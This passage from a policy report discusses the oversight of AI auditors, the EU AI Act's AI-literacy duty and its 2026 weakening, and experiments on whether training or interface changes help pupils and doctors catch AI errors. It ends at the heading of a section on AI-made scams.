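The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that restricted the other work auditors could do for companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Listed companies provide most of the board's money through a compulsory levy, and they still choose and pay their own auditors. But the board's inspectors re-examine a selection of audits, every year at the largest audit firms and at least every three years at smaller ones. The board can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies.

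The evidence suggests that these inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. His 2016 study covered auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, such as having stricter courts, which might explain some of the gap.

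In a 2020 study, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reasoned that investors who trust a company's accounts more will react more strongly when its profits are unexpectedly high or low. They found that share prices did react more strongly after the inspections began. Both studies measure the quality or credibility of accounts, but they don't show that investors lost less money to fraud.

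Inspection has not made auditing reliable. The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and some of them improved the paperwork in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

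Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The new state laws provide much less. The Illinois Act, as the law firms describe it, does not provide for routine inspections of auditors. California may investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the register, but New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that complaints are not a reliable safeguard. Employees of the developer and the auditor are best placed to notice a careless audit, and an outsider with a redacted report may have nothing specific to complain about.

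An AI oversight board would also have a harder job than the accountants' board. A bad financial audit often becomes apparent when a company goes bankrupt or corrects its accounts, so inspectors can learn which warning signs mattered, whereas a bad audit of catastrophic risk may have no visible consequence for years. An inspector could still repeat some of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, but only if the developer had kept that version and gave the inspector access to it. The Illinois law would be more useful to inspectors if it required developers to keep the model as well as the audit report, which they already have to keep.

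## The duty to teach AI literacy in Europe

Most of the EU's AI Act is about AI systems and their makers, but Article 4 concerns the people who use AI at work. Since 2 February 2025, it has required organisations that make or use AI to address their staff's AI literacy. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) calls this the first such duty to cover a whole economy. The EU weakened the duty in July 2026, six days before national regulators could start enforcing it.

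### What Article 4 first required

The duty applied to providers and deployers. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private purposes. The duty covered every kind of AI system, so it bound the small company that makes a CV-ranking tool, the employer that buys the tool, and a firm whose staff write advertisements with ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, an official set of questions and answers, the firm using ChatGPT should tell its staff about specific risks such as hallucination, where a model makes things up.

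Organisations had to consider their own staff and anyone else who operated AI on their behalf, such as contractors. A recruiter using a CV-ranking tool, for example, was supposed to learn its weaknesses. The Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions "affected persons", which would include the job applicants the tool ranked, but Article 4 didn't require anyone to teach them.

Organisations had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. What counted as sufficient depended on what staff already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect. The European Commission suggested that, at a minimum, staff should know what AI is, which systems their organisation uses and what can go wrong with them, and that the organisation should fit any further training to their jobs. Only asking staff to read a system's instructions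 would often be inadequate. But organisations didn't have to test anyone's knowledge or obtain a certificate, and they could document their efforts with an internal record of training.

National market surveillance authorities were to enforce the duty from August 2026, with penalties set by national law. The Commission expected a penalty to be more likely if someone could show that poor training had led to an incident. A person harmed by such an incident might also sue under national law, although the AI Act creates no right to compensation.

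### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the duty from organisations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept the duty but lowered the standard.

| Version | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as best they can |
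| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Final law, from July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |

In the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same groups of people as before. They must still consider these people's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training", the context of use and the people on whom they will use the system. The text adds that the obligation "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in "any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend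 common objectives.

Under the original wording, a regulator could have asked whether a recruiter knew enough to use the CV-ranking tool, but now it can ask only what her employer did to help her learn and whether that suited her job. The think tank interface points out that employers still have to make informed choices about the content and depth of what they offer, so a generic video for everyone might not be enough. But an employer that chose a suitable course has probably complied even if the recruiter learned nothing.

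The Commission's proposal gives three reasons for the change: a single rule did not suit every kind of organisation and was therefore ineffective, it burdened small firms in particular, and AI literacy should be a priority whatever the law requires. The first reason is weak because the original article already required organisations to adapt their efforts to their staff and systems, and the Commission's own guidance had stressed this flexibility. Nor could anyone have known that the duty was ineffective, since regulators could not yet enforce it. The final law repeats that strict obligations don't suit everyone but drops the claim that the duty was ineffective.

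The point about small firms is more convincing. If a bakery doesn't know what "sufficient" means, it may buy an expensive course to be safe. The Commission estimated that all its proposed amendments to the AI Act together would save €297 million to €433 million. It did no formal impact assessment, saying the changes were technical.

AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, rejected that justification. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates one-sided. Both criticised the wider package of digital reforms, but their objection fits the literacy proposal well, because the proposal moves a legal duty from companies to governments, which is more than a technical change.

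The EU's data protection bodies objected to the literacy proposal. EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended keeping the duty on organisations and said that any new duty on governments should add to it, not replace it. The final law largely follows this advice on who should act, but not on how much they should achieve. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the decision to keep the duty. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it benefits from a law that encourages employers to use them.

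The amendment did not change a separate training duty for high-risk systems. Employers that use such a system will have to make sure the people overseeing it are properly trained. That duty starts in December 2027, along with the other postponed rules. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's only training requirement for a recruiter who uses a CV-ranking tool.

### What employers taught

The Commission collects examples of AI literacy programmes and publishes them for others to copy. The April version of the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) listed 28 organisations. Fourteen had fully introduced their programmes, 13 had partly done so and one was still planning. Nineteen of the 28 had at least 250 employees, and more than half worked in information technology or telecommunications. Most European companies are small, but the collection contains few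 examples from small firms, which were the ones that worried the Commission.

One of the few small firms is AI & Partners, a Dutch company whose software helps clients find and classify their AI systems under the AI Act. Its programme is for its own staff and differs by role. Managers learn about strategy and risk, technical staff about system design, and human resources staff about fairness in recruitment. Employees who work directly with AI learn about their rights and duties. The teaching consists of self-paced modules, workshops and exercises based on realistic situations. The company describes the impact as "substantial" and says it monitors this with literacy assessments, feedback and usage data, but its entry doesn't include any results, the length of the course or the number of people who took it.

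The Italian insurer Generali trains its staff on a larger scale. *EU AI Act AI Literacy Practices in insurance*, a newsletter, describes an online platform with a foundation course for all employees and more advanced modules for those who work directly with AI or develop it. Generali began the programme in 2019, five years before the AI Act became law, so it was not a response to the Act.

The European Commission has a similar scheme for its own employees, with separate learning packages for general staff, managers and developers. It also holds regular question sessions and runs a forum where staff can ask AI experts for help. The sessions and forum could be more useful than a one-off course, because people often discover what they don't understand only when they start using a tool.

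The collection has since grown to more than 40 programmes. *AI talent, skills and literacy* states that the European Commission neither endorses nor evaluates them, and that copying one does not guarantee compliance. The organisations volunteered and wrote their own descriptions, so the collection is a good source of ideas for a training manager but poor evidence of what works.

Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 requires. They offer three possible reasons. Employers mostly train people to be productive, which doesn't teach them to notice misleading output. Nobody accredits the courses, so a seller can succeed with one that merely looks compliant. Researchers developed most of the existing literacy tests for students or the general public, not for workers using a particular tool.

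Their own proposal has three levels. Everyone in an organisation would learn the basics, people who use AI in their jobs would learn how their particular systems fail, and people who oversee high-risk systems would have their competence assessed at least once a year. They advise against certificates for now, because without a valid test a certificate would only show that someone had finished a course. Britain has introduced something similar to a certificate, a government-backed digital badge that people earn by completing short online courses and can show to employers.

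### Finland's Elements of AI

The best-known public programme, Elements of AI, is older than the AI Act. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 as a free online course for people with no background in the subject. Its six parts cover what AI is, how it solves problems, its real-world uses, machine learning, neural networks and AI's effects on society. The course is worth two European university credits, or roughly 50 to 60 hours of study, which is far more time than most employers would give an ordinary employee for training. To pass, a learner must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half of them right.

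Some of this teaching is relevant to judging AI systems at work. In one part, learners calculate how likely a patient is to have cancer after a positive test, and see that most positive results can be false when the disease is rare. A nurse who understood this would be less surprised that only about 12% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were right. But the course can't teach her how that model fails, or what to do when it raises an alert during a busy shift.

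The original goal was to teach 1% of Finns, about 55,000 people. Many signed up quickly, but finishing took longer. In January 2019, Politico reported that about 10,500 people had graduated, at least 4,000 of them outside Finland. That left at most about 6,500 in Finland, or 12% of the goal, after about eight months.

Finland later offered the course to the whole EU, again with the goal of reaching 1% of citizens, or about 4.5 million people. Velasco and colleagues write that more than a million people worldwide have completed it. That number may be too high, since the course's organisers have usually announced sign-ups rather than completions. Even a million completions, all in the EU, would be less than a quarter of the European goal.

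This is still an impressive number for a demanding course that nobody has to take. The exercises show that graduates learned something about AI, but no study appears to have tested whether they later caught more errors or made better decisions than similar people who hadn't taken the course. Self-selection is also a problem because the course is voluntary.

A school programme can avoid some of this self-selection by reaching pupils who would never choose an online course about neural networks. Estonia's AI Leap, announced in February 2025, planned to give 20,000 upper secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools and training from that September. Those numbers are enrolment plans and don't show what the pupils learned.

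### How many people have had training

Official statistics measure how many people use AI better than how many have learned about it. Velasco and colleagues cite a Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work tasks. The EU's statistical office reports that 20% of companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, so Article 4 affects a much larger share of workplaces in some countries than in others.

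The most useful official figure on training comes from a 2024 survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational education. About 15% of the workers surveyed, in several EU countries, had taken part in AI-related training. The survey predates the application of Article 4, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure the law's effect. Subtracting this figure from the share of workers who use AI wouldn't show how many use it without training, because the two surveys asked different people and some trained workers may not use AI at work. No comparable figure seems to exist for citizens in general.

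Governments outside the EU also tend to announce numbers of learners, which measure only coverage. In January 2026, Britain raised its training target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million by 2030. Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils when AI lessons became compulsory there.

An employer could measure behaviour fairly easily. It could occasionally place a plainly unqualified candidate among the five that the CV-ranking tool recommends, and compare how often trained and untrained recruiters reject that person. Researchers have run comparable experiments with students and doctors. Article 4 doesn't require such a test, and running one might create evidence that the employer's training had failed. New York employers similarly feared the results of their bias audits.

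### Who should carry the burden

Supporters of the duty argue that the maker of an AI system can't foresee every way people will use it. A hospital recruiter using the CV-ranking tool may know that nurses who trained abroad often have unfamiliar job titles, and may notice that the tool ranks them too low. The maker, which sells to every industry, could easily miss this. The European Commission also presents literacy as supporting the Act's rules on human oversight. Recruiters need to be able to tell when the tool is wrong to make good use of their right to overrule it.

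Critics reply that oversight by users often fails and that its failure protects the wrong people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system she barely controls goes wrong. Neither was writing about Article 4, but a training record could worsen the problem Elish describes. After a discriminatory hiring decision, an employer could use the record to argue that the recruiter had known the tool's limits.

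Some faults are also invisible to users, however well trained they are. If a recruiter sees only the five applicants a tool ranks highest out of 300, she can't notice that it has wrongly rejected a woman in 40th place. Even when a fault is visible, having the maker fix it is usually more reliable than relying on users to catch it. Suppose the maker has 400 customers with five recruiters each. If half of these 2,000 recruiters learn to spot a fault, and half of those remember to look for it, only 500 will catch it, whereas a fix by the maker would improve the tool for all 2,000.

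The critics' charge applies only partly to Article 4, which puts the duty on organisations, including the makers of AI tools, and does not penalise workers who fail to learn. The 2026 changes make the charge more serious because they lowered the standard employers must meet and postponed the makers' duty to test high-risk tools for bias. For now, a recruiter may be given a poor course and a tool that has not been tested for bias, and her manager may still blame her if something goes wrong.

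The supporters' argument justifies training people about things that only they can see, such as the unfamiliar job titles, but it doesn't justify leaving them to cope with faults the maker could have fixed. It also requires more than knowledge, because a recruiter with ten minutes to fill a vacancy, whose manager expects her to follow the ranking, will probably follow it whatever she has learned. From December 2027, employers will have to give the people who oversee high-risk systems both the training and the authority to do so.

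## Teaching students and doctors to catch AI errors

European law requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to check whether trained staff notice more errors. Researchers have tested this on pupils and doctors by giving them AI answers known to be right or wrong. A useful lesson should reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) without adding as much under-reliance (rejecting right ones). That has proved difficult, and some researchers have tried changing the software instead of teaching its users.

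### Two lessons for school pupils

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short lesson on Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Ten of the 72 invited schools took part, and the final analysis covered 36 pupils. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to a taught group or a control group. The 19 in the taught group read about how ChatGPT generates text, its main limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The 17 in the control group read only a general introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. On average, the lesson took 3.4 minutes longer to read than the introduction.

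Every pupil then saw eight maths puzzles meant for younger children, each with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four of the answers were right. The other four looked plausible at first but contained mistakes a careful reader could catch, such as giving an object's weight as minus 200 grams. Pupils decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined chose another from a list of four.

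The taught pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the control group, but with so few pupils that difference could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The effect size (Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread among pupils) was 0.78 for rejecting right answers, which researchers usually call medium to large, and only 0.25 for over-reliance, meaning accepting wrong answers. The experiment gives no good evidence that the teaching reduced over-reliance, though it was too small to rule out a useful reduction.

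Some of the rise in under-reliance may come from the experiment's design. When pupils declined ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the list the pupils saw next. A careful pupil might decline the answer to solve the puzzle herself, reach the same result and find it missing from the list. She would count as under-reliant, although outside the experiment she would have made no mistake.

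Such a lesson also seems limited because a text about ChatGPT can make pupils doubt an answer but doesn't teach them the maths they need to correct it. On the four puzzles that came with a wrong answer, pupils declined it 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right ones.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Working in small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

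Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group (d = 0.80). Both groups accepted most of the complete prompts, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made pupils reject every prompt. But the workshop group's final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3 in the control group.

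The school's timetable, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers had no measure of pupils' earlier ability in science. Of the 162 pupils who started, the analysis included 76 who attended the workshop and 40 who didn't. The researchers excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who didn't finish the exercises. If the pupils who missed the test were weaker or less interested, excluding them would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Such differences between the groups could well explain a gap of one point out of 20, but they less easily explain a doubling of the rate of follow-up questions.

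The French and Estonian results are less contradictory than they look. The French pupils practised the skill in a two-hour workshop, while the Estonians read a text for a few minutes. French pupils who doubted an answer could also ask the chatbot another question without rejecting a correct answer, whereas the Estonians could only accept or decline an answer. Clerc and colleagues measured how pupils handled prompts and follow-up questions, not how often they accepted planted errors, so the workshop might have done no better than the Estonian text on the Estonian test.

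Some short lessons have worked, so length can't be the whole explanation. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru also note that earlier experiments mostly involved university students and used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already know.

### When fewer accepted errors mean more mistakes

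Teachers and employers can be misled if they judge a lesson only by whether people accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose, for example, that an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that rejecting a right answer counts as a mistake just as accepting a wrong one does.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60% of 20 = 12 | 5% of 80 = 4 | 16 |
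| After the lesson | 50% of 20 = 10 | 20% of 80 = 16 | 26 |

Users make ten more mistakes after the lesson, even though over-reliance fell from 60% to 50%. They would make fewer mistakes (20) if they accepted every answer without reading it.

The outcome depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of right answers, the lesson prevents 0.10 × (1 − *p*) mistakes per answer and causes 0.15 × *p*. It therefore reduces mistakes only if

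0.10 × (1 − *p*) > 0.15 × *p*, or *p* < 0.4.

A lesson with these effects would help people who use a system that is wrong most of the time but harm anyone who uses a decent one.

But accepting a wrong diagnosis may do more harm than rejecting a right one, since the first may injure a patient and the second may only lead to another test. In the example, the lesson prevents two accepted errors but causes twelve needless rejections, so it is worthwhile if an accepted error does more than six times as much harm as a needless rejection. People can also reject a right answer, then work it out for themselves and lose only time. A hospital would need to know roughly how much harm each kind of mistake does before it could say whether a course had helped.

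The Estonian figures follow the same pattern as the example. Over eight puzzles, half of which the system answered correctly, the control group misjudged 3.0 answers on average and the taught group 3.4. If pupils had kept the same habits with a system that was right 80% of the time, the control group would have misjudged about 26 answers per hundred and the taught group about 39. The sample is too small for those numbers to be precise, but they show that the lesson looked better in the experiment than it would have with a more accurate system.

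How much suspicion people need also depends on how they already behave. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in about 15% of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion in about 4%. A general warning about AI errors would have addressed the less common problem, but might have led these students to ignore more correct suggestions.

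### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Doctors should find it easier than pupils to catch errors, because they know the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with other evidence or one's own judgement. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

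Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose 22 of the doctors to receive advice with planted errors for three of the patients. The other 22 received the model's advice unaltered. Three reviewers who didn't know which advice a doctor had received graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate (76.1% against 90.5%). Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

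Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The result shows that automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, which matters to any hospital that expects a course to remove it, but it doesn't show that training is useless. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then plant errors in the advice given to half of each group.

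The trial also had no doctors working without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from errors misleading doctors. Some of it probably came from the lack of sound advice, since even a doctor who spotted every planted error would have had no correct advice to help with those three patients. The 14 points may therefore overstate the automation bias.

An earlier trial shows how much trained doctors can gain from AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Of the 60 doctors recruited, 58 completed the study. According to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, the model was GPT-4o, and all the doctors had first done 20 hours of training that included recognising AI errors. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average,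 compared with 42.6% for those without it. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per patient.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have failed to use some of its good advice. But always deferring to the model would have made some answers worse, since LUMS reports that doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, attributes this to warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. A course that taught doctors to look for those features might let them keep outperforming the model in most of those cases without making them doubt its advice in the others.

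The Pakistani trial can't show how much the AI literacy course contributed to the doctors' large gain, because both of its groups had taken the course. An American trial published in 2024, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, found almost no gain. In it, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that benefits may be larger when doctors also get AI literacy training. But two other differences between the trials could also help explain the results. The American doctors scored 74% without AI, so they had less room to improve than the Pakistani doctors, who scored 42.6% without it, and the Pakistani trial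 used a newer model.

Long experience in a specialty only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so they still misjudged more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. Since years of reading mammograms didn't prevent these mistakes, a 20-hour course on AI probably wouldn't either.

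Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics, where researchers checked whether doctors' notes changed when a chatbot had prepared material about the patient. They detected no systematic difference in the notes on diagnosis, tests or treatment, which is evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the researchers did not plant errors to see whether doctors would follow them.

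### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

People who overestimate their own results have little reason to check them. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, tested how well people judge their work with AI. In the study, 246 people in the United States worked on 20 reasoning problems from the law school admission test and had to consult GPT-4o at least once per problem.

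They solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of people who worked without AI, but they thought they had solved 16.5. They also rated their confidence after each problem. The average rating was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in how far people misjudged their scores (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Two other parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, had no significant link to the size of the misjudgement. These results support a weaker claim than Professor Robin Welsch's statement, in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate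 our cognitive performance*, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

The participants also rated their own literacy. People who think highly of themselves may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores, and a course would not have caused either error. The finding is therefore weak evidence against teaching people about AI, but it is a good reason to distrust questionnaires that ask people how much they know. Clerc and colleagues similarly found that the answers pupils in France gave to questionnaires about AI did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. An employer who surveys staff after a course may learn only that they feel better informed.

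How participants used the model suggests what a better course could teach. According to Aalto University, most of them rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often copied the problem into the chat and accepted the model's answer. The French workshop directly addressed this habit, which may be why it changed pupils' behaviour more clearly than their attitudes.

### Changing the software instead

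A course has to influence decisions people make weeks later, possibly in a hurry. A change to the interface can work at the moment of the decision, and it reaches people who skipped the course. The best-known changes, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make it harder to accept an answer automatically, for example by requiring users to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

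*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But three forcing functions also failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

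Answering first also takes extra time on every decision, while a course takes time only once. If answering first adds one minute per patient, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would spend as much time on it in 40 working days as on a 20-hour course. After that, the course takes less time overall, provided that it works and its effect lasts. For a task people give to AI mainly to save time, answering first could remove most of the benefit.

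Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't by itself prevent over-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs. They all answered first, then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes bad, and could change their answers. The control group saw the plain advice, and the other three groups each saw it with one of the changes in the table.

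| Change to the advice | Effect on reliance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder to verify the information | Users distinguished good advice from bad more often on the logic questions, but not when estimating beans | Almost none, though people may learn to ignore it |
| Highlighting of words the model was uncertain about | Users resisted more bad advice on the logic questions | Users thought less of the advice, and fewer fully adopted good estimates |
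| An argument for an answer without the answer itself | Users resisted more bad advice in both tasks | Much more time to read the advice, and some good estimates ignored |

None of the changes detectably improved final performance. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% after advice. They would have been right 62% of the time if they had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct. The changes mostly made people rely less on advice of every kind, much as the Estonian lesson did. The simple reminder was the exception, and it worked in only one of the two tasks.

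Other experiments on warnings have had conflicting results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on a simulated medical task. In the first, students told that an AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a later experiment. But people with AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who did the task alone. The AI systematically made one type of error, and some participants kept making it after the AI's help had stopped, though the warning reduced this.

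In contrast, Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found that telling people to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice made them worse at classifying images. The results may differ because the advice was easier to check in Vicente and Matute's study. Their participants had to judge whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells, which most people can do without help. Peters and Scharlau's participants had to tell real photographs from AI-made ones, or sort shapes by rules they had to work out. People who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some of both when they try to be sceptical.

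A better signal would warn people about particular answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when the model begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the exact wording matters. This can help only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges at random, people will become as suspicious of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

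Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. All diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The researchers based both on the average of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

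Both groups had training, so the trial shows that changing the interface can improve on what training achieves alone. It doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light may also work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other models' answers to contain them. Models trained on similar data may well share ChatGPT's natural errors, and the light would then be green even though the advice was wrong. Running three more models for every question also costs money, though probably much less than a doctor's time.

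The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which paying people for accuracy only partly offset the effect of bad AI advice. The model was usually wrong on the questions the researchers chose. Payment raised the share of right answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. More motivation evidently does not make up for bad advice, so a manager who simply tells staff to be careful is unlikely to achieve much.

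### Whether the results hold for newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, and the French pupils mainly used its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. The traffic-light trial used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, which is still well behind the best models of late 2026. A leading model today would rarely fail a maths puzzle meant for 13-year-olds, so the Estonian results are not a good estimate of how many mistakes pupils make with AI now.

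The experiments are better evidence of how people react to an error once it occurs. When researchers plant an error in the advice, the outcome depends mainly on whether the reader notices it, and a better model doesn't make the reader more observant. People may even defer more to a system they have learned to trust. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 doesn't settle this, because it tested the warning signal and didn't compare doctors' reactions to older and newer models.

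A lesson that makes people generally more distrustful does more damage as models improve, unless the remaining errors are very harmful. Suppose the AI in the worked example is right 98 times out of 100 instead of 80. Before the lesson, users would accept 1.2 wrong answers and reject 4.9 right ones, for a total of about 6 mistakes. After it, they would accept 1.0 wrong answers and reject 19.6 right ones, for a total of about 21. Accepting every answer would lead to only 2 mistakes.

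Those errors are also likely to be harder to find, because a strong model will fail mostly on difficult problems, where checking takes the most effort and users are least able to do it. This favours lessons about facts the model doesn't have, such as a patient's circumstances, over lessons in spotting absurdities like an object with negative weight. It also favours checks that don't depend on the user's own knowledge, such as a second model or a link to a source.

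The experiments may also have made people more alert than they would be at work. In the two trials with planted errors, doctors saw serious mistakes in up to half of their cases. A doctor who sees one in every 50 cases has less reason to keep checking, and may have stopped by the time an error appears. Testing this would be expensive because it would take many more cases. In the 44-doctor trial, the 22 doctors with flawed advice had 132 cases, 66 of which contained a planted error. Researchers would need 3,300 cases to observe the same number of errors at a rate of one in 50.

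## Training people to recognise AI-made fakes and scams

Lessons in recognising fakes can go out of date even if people remember them perfectly, because scammers can change their lies once the public learns to spot them. A scammer who calls a woman in her son's cloned voice is deceiving her deliberately, whereas a doctor who gets wrong advice from a chatbot is dealing with a mistake.

### Phishing lessons at a hospital system

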